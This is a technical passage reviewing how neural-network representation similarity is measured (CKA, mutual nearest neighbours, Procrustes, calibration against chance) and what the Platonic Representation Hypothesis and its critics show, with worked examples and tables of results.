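Calibration has mattered most in a dispute over whether capable networks are becoming alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture that networks converge to a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives, on different data, or on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. They argue, among other things, that fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so networks that learn to do more have less room to differ.

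Their main evidence uses *mutual nearest neighbours*, the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. With n inputs, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), regardless of layer width.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 test tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, using ten neighbours and taking the highest overlap across layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images. The highest overlap was only 0.16, or fewer than two of the ten neighbours, but chance would give about 0.01.

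They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA may be too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. They also defined a score in between, centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which restricts CKA's sum to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks. The trend became clearer as the neighbourhood shrank. Hosseini and colleagues used CKNNA to compare image and text models.

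Researchers call such scores "local" because they depend on near neighbours, but each score still describes the whole set of inputs. In the eight-input example with k = 1, the first four inputs each have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the last four do not. The score is 0.5, with a chance level of 0.14, but it doesn't show which half of the inputs the networks agree on. To show that, one would have to report the eight shares separately.

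### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same images and captions with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured how closely each score tracked the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
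| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The high raw correlation for CKA is consistent with the weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a correlation can be high even if the score rises very little. Gröger and colleagues attributed most of the apparent convergence in global scores to width and depth. After calibration, they found no alignment using CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the actual distances between near neighbours. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how near they are.

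Passing this test shows only that the agreement is not due to chance. Untrained networks can pass it too, as the high CKA between untrained language models suggests, because shuffling also destroys similarity that comes from the inputs or the architecture. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, therefore compare scores with both chance and an untrained network. On 2,500 chest X-rays, pairs of public image models shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give 0.4%, but a network with random weights shared 3.6% with the public models, presumably because even an untrained network produces similar representations for images with similar brightness and layout.

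Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained their own models on X-rays. Two models trained from different random seeds on diagnostic labels shared only 6% to 10% of their neighbours, while two trained with any of four other objectives shared 41% to 80%. Whether networks share neighbours therefore depends on the training objective as well as on capability.

### How near the neighbours are

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%. In a set that small, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original images and captions but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps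 of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. With a million candidates, stronger language models matched vision models better when the comparison used the nearest 1%, but not when it used the ten nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the agreement that remains after calibration is coarse, closer to shared categories than to a shared representation.

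Shi and colleagues agree that keeping k fixed in a larger set means comparing finer distinctions, and they attribute the fall at least partly to this change of scale. In their test, doubling the number of images reduced the overlap by about a third for pairs of a vision and a language model and by about 14% for pairs of vision models. The overlap hardly changed for language models that differed only in their random seed. Pairs of a vision and a language model therefore lose more agreement at fine scales than pairs of the same kind, even though the scale changes equally for all pairs.

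### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. To separate the two, they built a global score that ignores the size of distances. The score is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, the overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size. It also ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as mutual nearest neighbours (rank correlation 0.968).

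They then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two networks disagree more about its length. The weight is exp(−|log q|/τ), where q is the ratio of the two lengths after rescaling. A smaller τ makes the weight fall faster.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
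| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule has to lower the scores, so the drop alone proves little. More informatively, the scores' growth with model size also weakened, to a similar degree for both. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

The evidence for the global part of this conclusion is weaker than the correlation of 0.968 makes it appear. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1. For nearly all pairs of models, there were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links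 grows with model size.

They also analyse what affects CKA but not neighbour overlap. Two networks may rank all distances in the same order but space them differently. Suppose three inputs have squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 in one network, and the same pairs have 10, 11 and 12 in the other. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but CKA is only 0.78, and shuffling the inputs in one network would give 0.70 on average. The networks may also disagree about the order itself. Such a disagreement lowers neighbour overlap only if it moves an input into or out of the k nearest, while CKA is also affected by disagreements about distant inputs.

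If different spacing were the main cause, networks could share a global structure that CKA misses. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of vision and language models by predicting one network's squared distances from the other's. After they accounted for a constant shift and a change of scale, allowing any increasing curve typically explained at most about another 0.1% of the discrepancy. Most of the remaining discrepancy came from the two networks ordering the distances differently.

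### When calibration reverses a trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration shows that global convergence is absent. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to determine the threshold for a maximum over layers, even if a different pair gives the best match. Suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.36 and 0.30. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.13 to 0.09.

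They found this pattern in real models. The values below are rank correlations between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trends for unbiased CKA and mutual nearest neighbours changed by at most 0.06, as expected for scores whose chance level is the same for every layer. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend for calibrated CKA also kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

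Their evidence is also limited because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, and three sizes fall into a given order by chance one time in six. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend. They had not predicted this reversal, so their account of the threshold doesn't explain every case.

Neighbour overlap also depends on such choices. Huh and colleagues clip the highest 5% of activation values before comparing networks, because transformers have a few units with extreme activations. When Shi and colleagues applied this clipping and subtracted the chance level, both CKA and neighbour overlap increased with size at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, with trends of 0.70 and 0.84. When they scaled each representation to length 1 without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

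## Checking a score against what the networks do

Two networks can have a similarity score far above chance and still behave differently, because behaviour depends on which parts of a representation the later layers use. In the eight-input example, linear CKA is 0.90. The two networks' outputs match for all eight inputs if the next layer in both uses only the sign of unit 1, but are opposite for inputs 6 and 7 if it uses only the sign of unit 2. The score is the same in both cases, so checking whether the networks behave alike also requires comparing their outputs.

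### Scores and odd-one-out choices

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, looked for a link between CKA and behaviour in dozens of image models. They used an odd-one-out task with sets of three photographs from THINGS. A model's choice was the photograph left over after pairing the two with the highest cosine similarity in its representation. Pairs of models with higher linear CKA made the same choice more often, and the researchers describe the correlation as high.

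However, the choices come from the models' internal representations, not their outputs, so some of this link is automatic. A CKA of exactly 1 means the distances between inputs are proportional in the two networks, so an odd-one-out task based on distances would give identical choices. The result is more informative about scores below 1, because a few extreme images can distort CKA but hardly affect the choices overall. The high correlation suggests that extreme images did not distort CKA much for these models.

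The result also doesn't extend to classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and how often its choices matched people's (r = 0.099). Two models can therefore classify objects equally well and still differ in which objects they represent as alike.

### Can a score identify the right model?

Another way to test a score is *model recovery*: researchers generate data from a known model and check whether that model scores highest among several candidates. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, describe one such test by Han and colleagues, who treated a network's activations as if they were brain recordings and compared them with candidate networks trained from other starting weights. The correct architecture had the highest CKA score whenever it was among the candidates. When it was missing,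 CKA did not reliably distinguish convolutional networks from transformers.

The test that left out the correct architecture is closer to brain research, where no candidate is an exact copy of the brain. The simulated recordings also contained no noise, which matters less when comparing two artificial networks, since researchers can usually measure their activations exactly. Given these results, CKA may be good for recognising a retrained copy of a network but less reliable for deciding which of several different networks is most like it.

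In the same study, linear regression, tested on inputs not used for fitting, identified most of the architectures. It was somewhat less likely than CKA to choose the wrong family when the correct architecture was missing. Avitan and Golan also point out that Kornblith and colleagues did not evaluate their regressions on new inputs in the layer-matching test. Overfitting may explain part of CKA's large lead over regression there.

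Avitan and Golan's own simulations included realistic noise. They fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices. They then used one model at a time to generate artificial choices that varied as much as people's do, and refitted all 20 models to those choices. Even with millions of choices to fit, the model that had generated them was the best predictor of new choices less than 80% of the time. Picking a model at random would be right 5% of the time.

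The errors were systematic, with some models tending to score best on data that other models had generated. Avitan and Golan attribute this mainly to the fitting, which changes each model's geometry. Fitting made the models better at predicting human choices but harder to tell apart. They did not test CKA, but their result is a reason not to treat linear regression as a simple remedy for CKA's problems.

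### High scores despite different organisation

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, an ICML workshop paper, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity scores change when a network's units become more specialised. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten MNIST digits. Some had an extra training objective that pulled together the activation patterns of units with the same preferred digit. These networks developed groups of units specialised for particular digits, whereas units in the ordinary networks tended to respond to several. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly.

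The comparison used 20 random seeds for each kind. The first four rows give similarity to ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant. The measure in the fourth row, based on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, fell by almost half. It treats each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs, and compares the shapes of the two clouds of units. In the networks with specialists, units that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other.

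Much of this follows from the scores' invariance to rotation. In the eight-input example, each of network X's two units responds to only four inputs. Rotating X's activations by 45 degrees would make both units respond to all eight without changing linear CKA.

The difference on blurred digits is harder to explain this way. If the next layer merely undid a rotation, the network would give the same answers for every image, blurred or not, so the two kinds of network must also differ in what they compute. Both kinds do poorly on blurred digits, and the difference is only 3.6 percentage points, but it is statistically significant. Computing CKA on the blurred digits would test whether the score misses this difference altogether or only on clean digits.

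Bertram and colleagues also found that, in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a random 5% of the neurons was enough for RSA and CKA scores close to the maximum. The scores stayed high even when the selected neurons came from a few clusters with similar responses. Yet for one set of recordings, in which mice viewed striped patterns, this clustered selection reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 0.80 to 0.20, a loss that the RSA and CKA scores did not reflect.

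### Equal scores with one brain area, different scores with others

A similar problem arises when researchers rank models by their similarity to the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. The study counted a model as tied with the best one for a brain area if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. For most areas, several models tied, including ones with different architectures, training data and objectives. With only ten people, the intervals may be wide, so some of these ties could disappear in a larger study.

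To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues compared each model with many brain areas. They first measured how similar an area in one person is to every visual area in another person, which gives a pattern of scores. For example, area V4 in one person might be most similar to V4 in the other, slightly less to a neighbouring area, and much less to areas that process motion. A model layer that resembles V4 should show a similar pattern of scores across those areas. If the layer matches the motion areas just as well as V4, its high score with V4 is weak evidence that it does what V4 does.

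The patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models with equivalent scores for one area could have very different patterns. The same check could work for two artificial networks. One could compare a layer of one network with all layers of the other, instead of reporting only the best-matching pair, and check whether the resulting pattern resembles that of a retrained copy.

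### Low scores for the same function

Low scores are also ambiguous. Davari and colleagues lowered CKA by moving points and by further training. The duplication argument in *Contravariance Theory* uses only two features, assumed to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance over the inputs. Network A has M units that compute feature 1 and one unit that computes feature 2. Network B has one unit for feature 1 and M for feature 2. Dividing the outgoing weights of each copy by M gives the next layer exactly the same input in both networks.

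Let q₁ and q₂ be the centered Gram matrices of the two features, scaled to norm 1. Their dot product is zero because the features are uncorrelated. Each copy adds its feature's matrix once more, so the Gram matrices are Mq₁ + q₂ for A and q₁ + Mq₂ for B. Their dot product is M + M, and each has norm √(M² + 1), so

CKA = 2M/(M² + 1).

| Copies of the repeated feature | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
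| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Linear regression would predict either network perfectly from the other, however many copies there were. Exact copies may be rare in trained networks, but changes of scale have the same effect. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying a unit's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not alter the network's output. Doing this to feature 1 in one network and feature 2 in the other has the same effect on CKA as making 100 copies of each, so CKA would again be 0.02.

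*Contravariance Theory* proposes fixing this by counting each distinct feature once, at a standard scale, before computing CKA. In the example, the score would then be 1 for any number of copies. In practice, the distinct features are hard to find because a trained network's units may overlap only partly.

### What a very high score guarantees

Although a low CKA is compatible with perfect linear prediction, a CKA close enough to 1 rules out poor linear prediction on the same inputs. *Contravariance Theory* proves a bound that one can express using the participation ratio d of the network to be predicted, provided it is at least as wide as the other one. Linear regression leaves at most this share of its variance unexplained:

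√(2r(1 − CKA)/d).

Here r is the rank of the difference between the two centered Gram matrices after rescaling them to the same norm. This rank is the number of independent directions in which they differ. In the eight-input example, r is 2, d is 1.6 and CKA is 0.90, so the bound is 0.5. The actual unexplained share is 0.25.

The guarantee is much weaker for wide layers. With r = 1,000 and d = 20, the bound is 1 at a CKA of 0.99, which guarantees nothing. At a CKA of 0.999 the bound is 0.32, so regression would explain at least 68% of the variance. Regression may do much better than the bound, but a CKA of 0.9 between two wide layers does not by itself guarantee that it will.

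The main theorem in *Contravariance Theory* shows that if two networks have no redundant units and the task is hard enough to need many units, close linear agreement between neighbouring layers forces individual units to match too. The choice of similarity measure would then matter less. The MNIST experiment is consistent with this, because recognising digits is easy enough to leave networks free to organise their units differently. Whether the theorem applies to large networks depends on how redundant they are. The 512-unit layer that worked nearly as well with 25 directions suggests that redundancy can be considerable.

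### How researchers test the measures

All these measures can fail in constructed cases, so testing them on ordinary networks is useful. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a classifier can do with a representation. They tested whether measures detect the removal of important directions, are not overly sensitive to a change of random seed, and track accuracy on data unlike the training data.

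CKA and CCA often did poorly on these tests, while Procrustes distance did consistently well. One reason may be that CKA gives much less weight than Procrustes does to directions with little variance, so removing such a direction may barely change the CKA score even if a classifier relies on it. However, none of the measures tracked accuracy on a set of difficult language examples involving numbers.

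*ReSi* is broader, covering 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed. For each pair, they measured the difference in accuracy and the average difference, over inputs, in the probabilities the networks gave each class. A good measure should give lower similarity to pairs that differ more. The table gives the rank correlations for one network and dataset of each type, and higher values are better.

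| Measure | Accuracy: graphs | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: images | Outputs: graphs | Outputs: text | Outputs: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SVCCA | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

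The measures mostly track differences in outputs better than differences in accuracy. This makes sense because two networks can have the same accuracy but make mistakes on different inputs. Even the highest value in the table, 0.63, leaves much of the variation in outputs unexplained. Networks that differ only in seed also vary little, which makes a high correlation hard to reach with any measure. A more varied group of networks might show a stronger link, though architecture and training data could then affect both the scores and the outputs.

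In another *ReSi* test, networks learned from data with an artificial cue to the correct label, and the cue was more reliable for some groups of networks than for others. For the image network, both CKA and RSA separated the groups perfectly. This is consistent with the mimic effect, because Dujmović and colleagues had designed their cues to preserve the geometry. For the text network, CKA scored only 0.38 out of 1, while neighbour overlap scored 0.64.

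No measure was best throughout. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Neighbour overlap was best for image models, and Procrustes always ranked in the top half. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the type of network and the property of interest.

How well the networks perform may matter too. *Contravariance Theory* discusses a comparison by Bo and colleagues in which RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than linear regression, but many of the networks had random filters and performed poorly. The theory predicts that linear regression would track behaviour better for capable networks, because duplication and scale would affect RSA and CKA without affecting behaviour, but this prediction is still untested.

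### Comparing predictions input by input

No similarity score tracks behaviour reliably, so it is better to measure behaviour directly, and with something finer than accuracy alone. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then received identical training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. CKA, averaged over two layers, was still only about 0.86, and the networks gave different answers for 3.1% of images.

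That is a lot of disagreement, because two networks that are each right 98.5% of the time can disagree on at most 3% of images, and only if they never make a mistake on the same one. Mutlu trained five pairs for longer, but this did not remove the difference. Yet the networks' representations were almost equally useful for recognizing digits. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on them with 500 examples per digit, their accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average.

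For a comparison of one's own, the following steps put predictions beside the similarity score:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs, and save their predictions and class probabilities along with their representations.
2. Compute the share of inputs for which the predicted classes differ, and the difference between the class probabilities for each input.
3. Compute an input-level score, such as PNKA, for the same inputs.
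4. Check whether the inputs with different predictions have lower scores than the rest, as Kolling and colleagues found for image classifiers.
5. Examine the inputs for which the two comparisons conflict, and repeat the comparison on altered inputs, such as blurred images.

Suppose two medical models have a CKA of 0.95 but disagree on 300 of 10,000 scans. If those 300 scans have low input-level similarity scores, the models represent them differently. If the scores are high, the representations may differ along a direction with too little variance to affect the score, or the later layers may use similar representations differently. To separate these explanations, one can train a new linear classifier on each model's representations, using the same labelled scans, and test both on the 300. If the new classifiers mostly agree, the original later layers are the likelier cause. If they still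 disagree, the representations probably differ in a way the score doesn't reflect.

Conversely, two networks can make the same predictions but get a low similarity score. To investigate why, one can fit a linear regression from one network's representations to the other's and test it on new inputs. If the regression predicts well, the networks contain much the same information but weight it differently, as in the duplication example. If it fails, they may be reaching the same answer from different features. Altered inputs can test this further. If one network relies on shape and the other on texture, their predictions should differ on a picture of a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin.
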